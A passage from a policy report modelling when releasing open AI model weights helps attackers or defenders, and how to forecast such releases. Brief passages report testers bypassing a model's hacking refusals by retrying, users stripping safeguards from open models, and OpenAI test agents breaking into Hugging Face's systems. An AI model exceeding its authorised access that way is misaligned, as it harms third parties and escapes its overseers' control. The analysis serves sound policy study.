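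Amodei would rather settle the question by testing, which would be mandatory for all models, open or closed, above a certain level of capability. The decision would then rest on evidence about the model instead of a count of opinions. This would not fully remove the worry about incumbents, because somebody has to choose the tests and the passing score, and the companies that know most about both already sell the leading models.

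## What a release or a refusal changes for attackers and defenders

Whether a pivotal lab's release does good or harm depends on who uses the new capability before a substitute arrives, and for what.

Marginal risk is the harm people can do with a new model minus the harm they could already do with substitutes. On Raschka's scale, open models would have been at most 84 days further behind in early December if no Chinese lab had published weights. Much of the misuse of those labs' models, and much of the useful work done with them, would therefore have happened anyway, up to 84 days later. But some harm is more than a matter of timing, because a substitute that arrived later would not undo a pandemic that someone had used a model to start in those 84 days.

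The risk also depends on what each attacker already has. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on AISI's simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking until then. The best American closed models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5. K3's release therefore gained about six steps for an attacker who could use only open models, but no new ability for one who had stolen one of those closed models or could get around its safeguards.

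A release can still help that attacker by making attacks cheaper or harder to monitor. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on the same network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### Who could get the capability anyway?

Commey models a release by asking how soon each group of attackers or defenders would find a substitute if the weights weren't released. Skilled attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers and small companies, mostly can't. Opportunistic attackers misuse whatever is easy to get.

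Each group finds substitutes at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, so it waits 1/λ years on average. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers, who wait just over a year on average, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who wait about 17 months. He chose these figures for illustration, since nobody has measured them. The rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.5 for theft and 0.45 for rival releases has a total rate of 0.95.

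The chance that a group has found a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). An immediate release raises that chance to 100%, so the group gains

gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. The table gives the gains after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39 points |
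| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | About 0% | About 100 points |

Given these rates, withholding the model delays ordinary defenders more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop. But opportunists gain the most from a release, because they have no other way to get the capability.

Which group gains more from a release depends partly on how quickly each would find a substitute. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, a release adds 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders. It also depends on how useful the model is to each group. Suppose attackers would take six months on average to find a substitute and defenders two years, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. The attackers still gain slightly more from a release (0.68 against 0.61).

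Even with a correct table of gains, deciding whether to publish requires estimating how much damage each group would do or prevent with the capability, and adding any irreversible losses.

### When release beats control

Commey also finds the point at which publishing becomes better than keeping control. He discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.35, so harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today. In the simple version of his model, a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm that skilled attackers could do with the model happens even if the lab withholds it. The comparison is then

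advantage of release = A + H × λ/(λ + ρ)

A is the advantage release would have if skilled attackers never found a substitute, and it is usually negative. H is the total harm these attackers would do if they had the model from the start.

Suppose A is −2 and H is 3. Release is then better than refusal if more than two thirds of the attackers' harm would happen anyway. At Commey's discount rate, that requires a λ above 0.7, or an average wait below about 17 months. At his baseline λ of 0.95, about 73% of the harm would happen anyway, and release is better by 0.19.

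There may be no threshold. If A is −3.5, perhaps because opportunists would do a lot of damage, control is better no matter how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. If A is positive, because the model is very useful and hard to misuse, release is always better. A is higher if many independent defenders would find and fix problems that a few chosen ones would miss.

The discount rate matters a lot. At 5% a year instead of 35%, about 95% of the harm from skilled attackers would happen anyway. Attackers in this model keep doing harm indefinitely, so a year's delay is small compared with the years that follow. Delay is worth more if defenders can use the year to make later attacks fail.

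### The chance that a head start works

In a defender-first window, a lab gives the model to selected defenders and publishes it later. The window works only if the defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, and the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one side succeeds before the window closes.

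| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Chance that a one-year window works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 32% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 70% |

The 11% case is Commey's own example, and the 70% case uses his baseline rates. In the 11% case, an unlimited window would hardly help, because attackers would still win the race eight times out of nine. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance to 20%.

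Those baseline rates may be too slow for hacking, since AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. If attackers waited five and a half months for an open model, defenders who take two years on average would be ready in time in about 20% of cases, and defenders who average five months would be ready in about 68%. An attacker with a faster route, such as theft, would leave defenders less time.

### How often each policy wins

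Commey's full model compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. He assumes that skilled attackers can remove the safeguards, and that the safeguards deter 62% of misuse by opportunists but also make defenders 13% less effective. The 62% may be too high, because when V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

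With the baseline numbers, a 1.72-year window does best, slightly ahead of safeguarded weights. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because he capped windows at two years and the result is close to that limit.

He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded weights were best in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares changed when he repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

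| Ranges | Controlled access | Window or safeguarded weights | Minimally restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7.7% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| Reference | 18.3% | 74.9% | 6.8% |
| Wide | 32.3% | 57.1% | 10.6% |

In the wide ranges, safeguarded weights lead controlled access only narrowly, 33.4% to 32.3%. Someone who thinks very heavy misuse is plausible, or that openness might bring no benefit, would allow for cases where controlled access does better.

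The benefits of openness matter at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access came out ahead in 31.5% of the combinations where those benefits were smallest and 6.5% of those where they were largest. It came out ahead in 25.3% of combinations where attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. Two people could therefore fully agree about attackers and still disagree about a release because they value privacy and competition differently.

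### Why defenders might need the model first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a more confident conclusion about early access. They model a race over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each attempt at a step takes a week and is more likely to succeed with a better AI model.

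Landolt and colleagues estimated the chances of success by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts who studied benchmark results. These estimates are weak evidence, but they are enough to show how the race between attackers and defenders works. The simulated panel estimated that moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview raises the chance of building an exploit in a given week from 14% to 26%, but raises the chance of writing a patch only from 24% to 31%. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, and adding up the average times for all the steps gives each side's average total time.

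| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender does better in absolute terms, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender switches, the defender leads by a week and a half.

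In the full game, an attacker can also find the flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch. Early access is still better than both simultaneous release and an embargo that keeps the model from everyone. With two flaws, the lab's best choice is a 24-week window, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release. With one flaw, the typical best window is only 12 weeks, so the exact length deserves little weight. But when Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

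The main difference from Commey's model is that attackers have no other route to the new AI model during the window, so they stay a generation behind until the lab publishes it. Setting λ to zero in Commey's formula represents this. It would raise the success rate in his example from 11% to 39%, or to 63% if the window lasted two years. Attackers gain nothing during the window, so the lab ends it mainly because waiting hurts its own interests.

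Landolt and colleagues also treat the defenders as one player who fixes the flaw for everybody, whereas Commey's window reaches only some defenders. The embargo in Landolt and colleagues' model is a weak alternative, since a lab can offer monitored hosted access without publishing the weights. A window is also the better choice at Commey's baseline, so the two models' results are closer than they seem. They differ when attackers have a fast route of their own.

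About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, an open model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3, appeared. A 24-week window would have ended at about the same time, so most of it could have been useful, but extending it would not have kept the capability from attackers for much longer.

### How much protection early access has produced

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla, one of those partners, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

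Progress in open-source software has been slower. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Its count doesn't show how many users had installed the patches. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower figure from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

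Defenders are faster than these figures suggest. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between September and November, so many maintainers had only just received their reports. Some reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, had checked 34 of the 45 he received, and 19 of those 34 described no vulnerability.

False alarms take up maintainers' time, though. Anthropic itself says that finding flaws has become much easier and that the bottleneck is now people's capacity to check, report and patch them. In Commey's terms, a better model changes μ little if defenders are waiting for an overworked volunteer. Mozilla has paid engineers and ships updates directly to its users, so its success may not generalize to smaller projects.

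### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, companies and officials were debating the same issue in less mathematical terms. Axios reported that Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation.

Nvidia's chief executive led the 24 July letter against restricting open weights. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also expect many independent teams to find more flaws, and want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

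Amodei replied in a 27 July statement on Anthropic's website that his company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". A ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect firms like Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation. He also fears misuse and proposes mandatory tests to prevent it. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

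The signatories and Amodei both oppose a ban and accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they disagree about what this implies for models near the frontier. The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants evidence before the weights are released. Rules adopted after a harm can apply to the next model, but they can't undo the release that caused it.

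An Astral Codex Ten essay argues for waiting anyway. It predicts that AI will make a biological attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will react strongly to the first small disaster, so a minor attack would serve as a warning. The essay acknowledges that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none might happen between those two stages. Even if one did, labs might by then have published models much more capable than the one the attacker used.

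The signatories and Amodei also worry about different concentrations of power. The signatories fear that a few closed providers would become "single points of failure" that everybody depends on. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but he doesn't answer that concern in his statement. The concern makes a large difference in Commey's model, where the share of combinations in which controlled access wins falls from 25.8% to 12.7% as the possible loss from a failure or abuse of a controlled system rises.

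The signatories' clearest factual disagreement with Amodei is over their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei has good reason to doubt this for biology. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, took far longer than a capable model might need to help someone make a weapon. The signatories' claim is stronger for software, because a maintainer can copy a patch to millions of machines.

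An incident at Hugging Face that month supports the signatories. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems, and its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. Commey recounts that the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. This shows why defenders may need an open model, but not that they need one at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models.

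By October, defenders were under much more pressure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert thinks reports of overworked security teams may mean that the system is working. Defenders using closed models also find flaws, so a rise in disclosures does not by itself show that open models caused the problem or that attackers are ahead.

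### When a lab's interests point the wrong way

Even a lab that estimated all of this correctly might make the wrong choice for the world as a whole, because it doesn't receive all the benefits or bear all the harm. Suppose that publishing a model would bring users and defenders benefits of 10 and cause harm of 6, for a net gain of 4. The lab sells hosted access and would lose sales of 5 to the free version. Its customers would save that money, so the world's net gain would still be 4, but the lab would be worse off and would therefore withhold the model.

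Suppose a cloud company would earn 3 by publishing a different model, others would gain 4, and the harm would be 12. The world would lose 5 on net. If the company bears a tenth of the harm, it gains 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, so it publishes.

Commey therefore calls the lab's own ranking a poor guide to the social ranking. A lab that restricts access also keeps data about its users, whether or not the restriction improves security.

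Each side in July had a commercial interest, but that doesn't show which side is right about attackers and defenders. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models.

A lab's private interest can also make a defender-first window too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues assume that the lab counts the defenders' welfare in full and loses money while it waits, and even then its window may be too short for society. A lab that cared less about the defenders would make the window even shorter. But a lab that charges selected customers for early access may earn more by waiting, and could keep the window open long after attackers have found a substitute.

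Making labs pay for more of the harm would correct only one of these mistakes. The cloud company would stop publishing its dangerous model once it had to pay for more than a quarter of the harm, but the lab that wrongly withholds a useful model would have another reason to keep it closed.

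## How to forecast whether weights will be released

The effect of a release depends on how soon someone else would release the weights of an equally good model. Only about fifteen labs matter, so a forecaster can separately estimate each lab's chance of releasing weights and combine the estimates.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

A good forecasting question specifies a test and a score, what counts as publication, which licences qualify, and a deadline. For example, will anyone let the public download the weights of a model that scores at least 368 on Raschka's scale, under a licence that allows commercial use, before 1 July 2027? In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and the best open model scored 337. The question should also specify whether a leak counts.

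Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* asks when a model trained with a given amount of computing power will be "downloadable by the general public", which is hard to misread. In early 2026, the betting site Polymarket used a looser criterion for the release of DeepSeek's V4. Under the rules reproduced in Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by...?*, any public access was enough, including an open beta, so the market could have paid out on a model whose weights nobody could download.

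The measure of capability matters just as much. In late 2024, Time reported Epoch's finding that open models were about a year behind closed ones. Epoch later estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes all of 2024. These figures can't both describe the same quantity, so a question about "the gap" has to specify the index and what counts as catching up.

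Traders on the forecasting site Manifold gave a 75% chance of "yes" to *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, but one commenter objected that the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023 and that the claim was impossible to test. A question by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, copied in Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, is more precise. It dates a closed model from when a broad audience can use it and an open one from when people can download it. The open model has to match the closed one's average score across a diverse range of benchmarks.

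### Combining the labs

The next step is to list the labs that could meet the conditions and estimate two numbers for each:

p = chance of having such a model by the deadline × chance of publishing it

The chance that a lab will release near-frontier weights is the chance that it will have such a model multiplied by the chance that it would then publish the weights. If these are two-thirds and three-quarters, the overall chance is 50%. It helps to estimate them separately because different evidence bears on each. A chip shortage affects whether the lab will have the model, and a new business plan affects whether it will publish. The second estimate should be for a near-frontier model specifically, because a lab that publishes everything it makes today may hesitate once its model is good enough to sell.

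If the labs' decisions are independent, there is no release only if every lab fails to publish:

P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With five labs at 50% each, the chance of no release is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) similarly splits up a harder question, whether an open model will rank first on a major leaderboard for at least a quarter of 2027. It gives open models a 35–45% chance of reaching first place and a 13% chance of holding it for long enough, which implies that about one in three of those that reach it would last. It also says that the typical leader is displaced after about seven weeks. If leads end at a constant rate, about 28% last the required thirteen weeks, which would give an overall chance of about 11%. The 13% is therefore plausible, particularly since an open model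 could also lead several times for shorter periods.

### When one government can close several labs

Now suppose that four of the five labs share a government, which has a 20% chance of stopping all four from publishing. Each lab's overall chance is still 50%, so each of the four must have a 62.5% chance if the government doesn't intervene (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The calculation then has three steps:

1. If the government does not intervene, all four fail to publish with probability 0.375⁴, or about 2%.
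2. Including the possible intervention, the chance that none of the four publishes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 21.6%.
3. The fifth lab also fails to publish half the time, so the chance of no release is 10.8%.

This is more than three times the 3.1% under independence, although no single lab has become less likely to publish.

| Chance that the government stops all four | Each lab's chance if it doesn't | Chance of no release |
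|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 20.0% |

A forecaster has to be clear about whether the 50% already allows for government action. If it is each lab's chance without intervention, each of the four has only a 40% chance once intervention is included, and the chance of no release is 12.5%.

Adding a fifth lab under the same government would lower the chance of no release only slightly, from 10.8% to 10.3%, but adding a second lab outside that country would lower it to 5.4%. Amazon, Mistral and Reflection therefore matter more to a forecast than their rank suggests, if they can reach the capability level the question specifies.

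American chip rules or a block on distillation could also delay several Chinese labs at once. A careful forecast therefore accounts for events that affect many labs at once, both in their chances of having a near-frontier model and in their chances of publishing its weights.

### From probabilities to dates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a lab has probability p of publishing within a year and the rate stays constant, then

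λ = −ln(1 − p)

A 50% chance of release within a year corresponds to a rate of 0.69 a year. The rates of independent labs can be summed, as in Commey's model of substitutes. With a total rate of Λ, the chance of no release by time t is e^(−Λt), and the average wait for the first release is 1/Λ.

Five labs that each average 0.69 releases per year have a total rate of 3.47 per year, so the average wait for the first release is 105 days. If one lab stops publishing, the average wait rises to 132 days. Real labs' release rates differ widely, so the next table uses unequal rates.

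| Lab that leaves | Its rate per year | Average wait without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 days | – |
| E | 0.2 | 96 days | 5 days |
| D | 0.3 | 99 days | 7 days |
| C | 0.5 | 104 days | 13 days |
| B | 1 | 122 days | 30 days |
| A | 2 | 183 days | 91 days |

Lab A accounts for half of the total rate, so its exit doubles the wait.

The common shock changes the average much more than the typical case. Suppose the government in the earlier example decides at the start of the year, and any closure lasts indefinitely. The average wait rises from 105 days to 169, but the median wait, by which a release is as likely as not, only falls from 73 days to 71. In four cases out of five, the labs publish slightly sooner than they would without the shock, and in the fifth everyone waits for the one lab outside the country. If that lab also stops releasing weights, a fifth of the cases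 have no release and there is no meaningful average. It is then better to give the median along with the chance that nothing is released within a year or two.

Labs work in cycles, so a forecast that gives a lab a very low release rate just after a release, and a rising one as the next becomes due, is better than one that uses a constant rate. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, Moonshot published versions of Kimi K2 at intervals of 55, 62, 82 and 83 days. The weights of K3.1 Pro came 100 days after those of K3. At a constant rate with an average interval of 70 days, about 40% of intervals would be shorter than five weeks, but none of Moonshot's was. Another 100-day interval would put its next weights in mid-February 2027, though the chip rule of November 2026 is a reason to expect a longer wait.

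### Signals that should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if the lab will publish ÷ chance of the signal if it won't)

Registration under China's rule can be evidence that a lab will release weights. Suppose 80% of the Chinese labs that will publish have registered their model for open release a month beforehand, along with 10% of those that won't. Registration would multiply the odds of release by eight, raising a 50% estimate to 89%, and no registration would lower it to 18%. But outsiders learn of most registrations only if the company discloses them. MiniMax did so because it is listed in Hong Kong. A private company's silence is much weaker evidence against release than a listed company's.

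| Signal | Reason to raise the estimate | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The lab is falling behind its rivals | Its next model may lead the world |
| Revenue | It sells computing or other services | It starts charging for its best model |
| Funding or listing | Investors are backing an open strategy | Investors expect income from access |
| Leadership | New leaders have published weights before | New leaders were hired to build a paid product |
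| Licence terms | The lab can charge large hosts for open weights | It adds conditions that the question rules out |
| Chip supply | It can't serve its customers alone | It can't finish the model in time |
| Government approval | It has registered or passed a review | Officials delay approval or change the rules |

New funding helps forecast a release when it has a clear purpose. In October 2025, Reflection raised $2 billion as "America's open frontier lab", according to State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*. Reflection published Beam a year later. DeepSeek's funding is harder to interpret. The Information reported in the spring of 2026 that the company was seeking outside capital for the first time. DeepSeek has published weights since, but it has adopted a policy that makes each download a separate decision.

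A stricter licence that lets a lab charge the companies hosting its model could make the lab more likely to release weights at all, but less likely to release them under a permissive licence.

A chip shortage can delay a lab's next model but encourage the lab to release the current one's weights. The Information reported that DeepSeek's V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips, which should make the company's service somewhat less exposed to American export controls.

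Rank and leadership deserve less weight, since neither explains the past reversals well.

### What a promise is worth

Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro about when it had promised, while Meta took 66 days to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2 after promising them in the "coming weeks".

Elon Musk's record is worse. In August 2025, his company xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, and he said those of Grok 3 would follow in about six months (*Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, The National, 2025). When asked about it the following February, he answered "Yes" (*Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, TechBriefly, 2026). A year after the promise, xAI still hadn't published the weights, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. The summary is a weak source for the model's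 status, but xAI had clearly missed the six-month date.

Four promises aren't enough to calculate a reliable rate. Moonshot's were the easiest to believe in advance, because the models were finished, the dates were exact and only weeks away, and for K3 the company was already preparing hosts. A forecaster might reasonably give such a promise a 90% chance of coming true within a week of its date. A chief executive's remark about what will happen in six months justifies a much lower probability, perhaps only modestly above the lab's usual rate. The model may also not matter much by then. Grok 3 was already a year old in February 2026, when the best open models trailed closed ones by only a few months.

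Even labs that sincerely promise to release weights may not do so if a shock affects them all. For example, if a government intervenes after the announcements but before the releases, several labs may break their promises in the same week.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several published forecasts about open models have since resolved. Two are prices from Polymarket's DeepSeek V4 market, recorded in PolyPulse's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31?* and *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?*. Manifold traders bet on OpenAI's next open model in *What will be true of OpenAI's open-weight model?*. Forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* shortly before 2025 began. The remaining two come from *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a LessWrong post that gives probabilities for an annual report's predictions.

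| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier open-source model exists on 1 January 2025 (Metaculus) | 15% | Yes |
| OpenAI releases a new open-weight model before September 2025 (Manifold) | 88% | Yes, on 5 August |
| A major lab returns to open-sourcing frontier models to please the US administration (LessWrong post) | 15% | Graded yes |
| A Chinese lab leads a major leaderboard (Manifold, quoted in the same post) | 34% | Graded yes |
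| DeepSeek releases V4 by 31 March 2026 (Polymarket) | 33.5% | No |
| DeepSeek releases V4 by 15 April 2026 (Polymarket) | 61.5% | No, it came on 24 April |

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. These six forecasts average 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would score by always answering 50%.

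But two of the outcomes depend on generous grading. The LessWrong post counted at most five labs as major and described only xAI as a realistic candidate to reopen. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) instead graded the prediction a hit because Poolside and Nvidia had published weights and Reflection had committed to do so. It had said beforehand that a commitment would count. It also graded the leaderboard prediction a hit because Kimi K3 came first on one coding leaderboard, though it noted that K3 did not lead overall. If both had counted as misses, the average score would be 0.23, slightly better than guessing. Six forecasts are too few to show much about forecasters' skill, but these show that a prediction's wording can strongly affect its score.

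Metaculus also had trouble with wording. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) wrote one question about frontier open-source models to cover several years. It resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 version.

Forecasts of exact release dates have mostly been too early. *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (Sharma, 2026) relayed a report on 9 January 2026 that V4 would come out the next month. V4 was at least 55 days late. On 3 April, The Information correctly predicted that it would come out within weeks. Unnamed sources seem more useful once a model is nearly finished.

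Several forecasters were too pessimistic about whether open models would keep up. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that open source would fade as American labs guarded their methods. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades this prediction as wrong, and would reconsider only if the gap between open and closed models exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models. In his question, Carlini assumed a delay of about 24 months that had been fairly steady since GPT-2, and cited GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as the latest example. Time put those two models only 16 months apart, and the gap soon shrank much further.

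Anthropic's forecast about hacking was closer. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK. Z.ai published a model with similar abilities about five months after Mythos Preview, though that is one company rather than the many Anthropic expected.

People also get the trend right and the company wrong, a mistake that State of AI Report finds in its own record. In late 2024, Time suggested that Meta's Llama 4 could narrow the gap, but DeepSeek's R1 narrowed it first, and Llama 4 disappointed. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) likewise marked himself wrong for predicting that Meta would start charging for Llama that year. Meta turned towards paid access in 2026, but with a new closed model.

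It is usually easier to forecast that some lab will release weights than to forecast which one, because the lead can change quickly. On Epoch's index, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 overtook Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot retook the lead with K2.6 thirteen days later.

### Trends that meet a policy change

Dborin's trend line for the gap between open and closed models reached zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days for that date. Dborin had doubted the line because much of the improvement was in coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. A lag that small can't keep shrinking at the same pace for long unless open models overtake closed ones.

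Forecasts based on trend lines also depend on labs remaining free to publish. Astral Codex Ten expects the gap to stay at about six months, but also expects governments to ban open weights after the first serious incident. The six-month forecast can hold only until the ban, after which the gap would keep growing.

It is better to forecast the gap between open-weight and frontier models separately with and without a ban on releases. Suppose there is an 80% chance that there is no ban and the gap is four months next December, and a 20% chance that a ban takes effect now and the gap grows to fifteen months by then. The average is about six months, which describes neither case. A hospital that plans to upgrade its model every year needs to know there is a 20% chance that no upgrade will arrive.

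### Announcements that get counted as releases

Tunguz (2026) wrote that Moonshot "shipped" Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on 16 July, eleven days before anyone could download the weights. He also listed Meta's Muse Spark among that spring's open-source releases, although Meta had kept it closed. Someone who used his list to estimate how often labs release weights would overestimate the rate and date K3's release too early.

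A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by checking for a public download before counting a release. They can also keep a separate record of announcements, including unkept promises, with the date of each promise and the date the weights appeared, if they did. After a few years, that record would give a much better estimate of how reliable promises are than the four cases above.

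## Policies that change who decides and what follows

Lawmakers can change the lab incentives and government rules that a forecaster takes as given. Some policies aim to improve the judgment of whoever decides on a release. Others change what a lab gains by publishing, or how many labs are free to publish. A few, such as faster patching, limit the damage from dangerous weights no matter who released them.

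### Shared tests and tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a lab may open a model only as far as it can show is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set danger thresholds and write the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was useful to science, the lab would give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could not download the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

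One careless recipient of a vetted download can make a restricted release public, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. A sandbox avoids this risk.

Experts also disagree about where the thresholds belong. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. Both found that making such a weapon with AI still takes a lot of expertise. But the RAND Corporation, which studied general language models, warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level in biology, while the US National Academies of Sciences, which focused on specialised design tools, conveyed much less urgency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a more basic objection, that the evaluations, audits and purchasing requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that don't exist yet.

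Good tests would still help a lot. If they halved the size of the errors made by the five well-meaning labs in the earlier example, the chance that at least one publishes a release worth −1 would fall from 58% to 11%. Requiring each lab to get its own government's approval would reduce the chance to about the same level.

Users can remove the safeguards an open-weight model had when it was tested. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that this is no reason to exempt open models from the review, because people can strip safeguards from closed models too. That's true, but a closed lab can ban a customer who does it. A test for open weights should therefore measure what the model can do after someone has tried to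 remove its safeguards, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did.

Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. A strict test would work like a ban for models with dangerous abilities, since no known safeguard reliably survives in a downloaded copy. Researchers are working on tamper-resistant models and on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from the weights. Petropoulos and colleagues report that critics say these methods damage useful abilities or that users can get around them, but they think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

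Tests do nothing about a lab that understands the danger and publishes anyway because it expects to profit.

### Liability and procurement

Liability makes a lab pay for more of the harm it causes, which raises χ in Commey's formula for a lab's payoff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one version in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This suits an AI agent that breaks into a company during a test. It seems a poorer fit for misuse of open weights, because a downloaded model usually does what the criminal running it intends.

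A different House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a model, and with open weights, whoever adapted the model may be anonymous.

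A court can't take more from a lab than the lab owns. The damages for a pandemic would exceed the value of any start-up, so even a fully liable start-up could ignore most of the worst-case harm.

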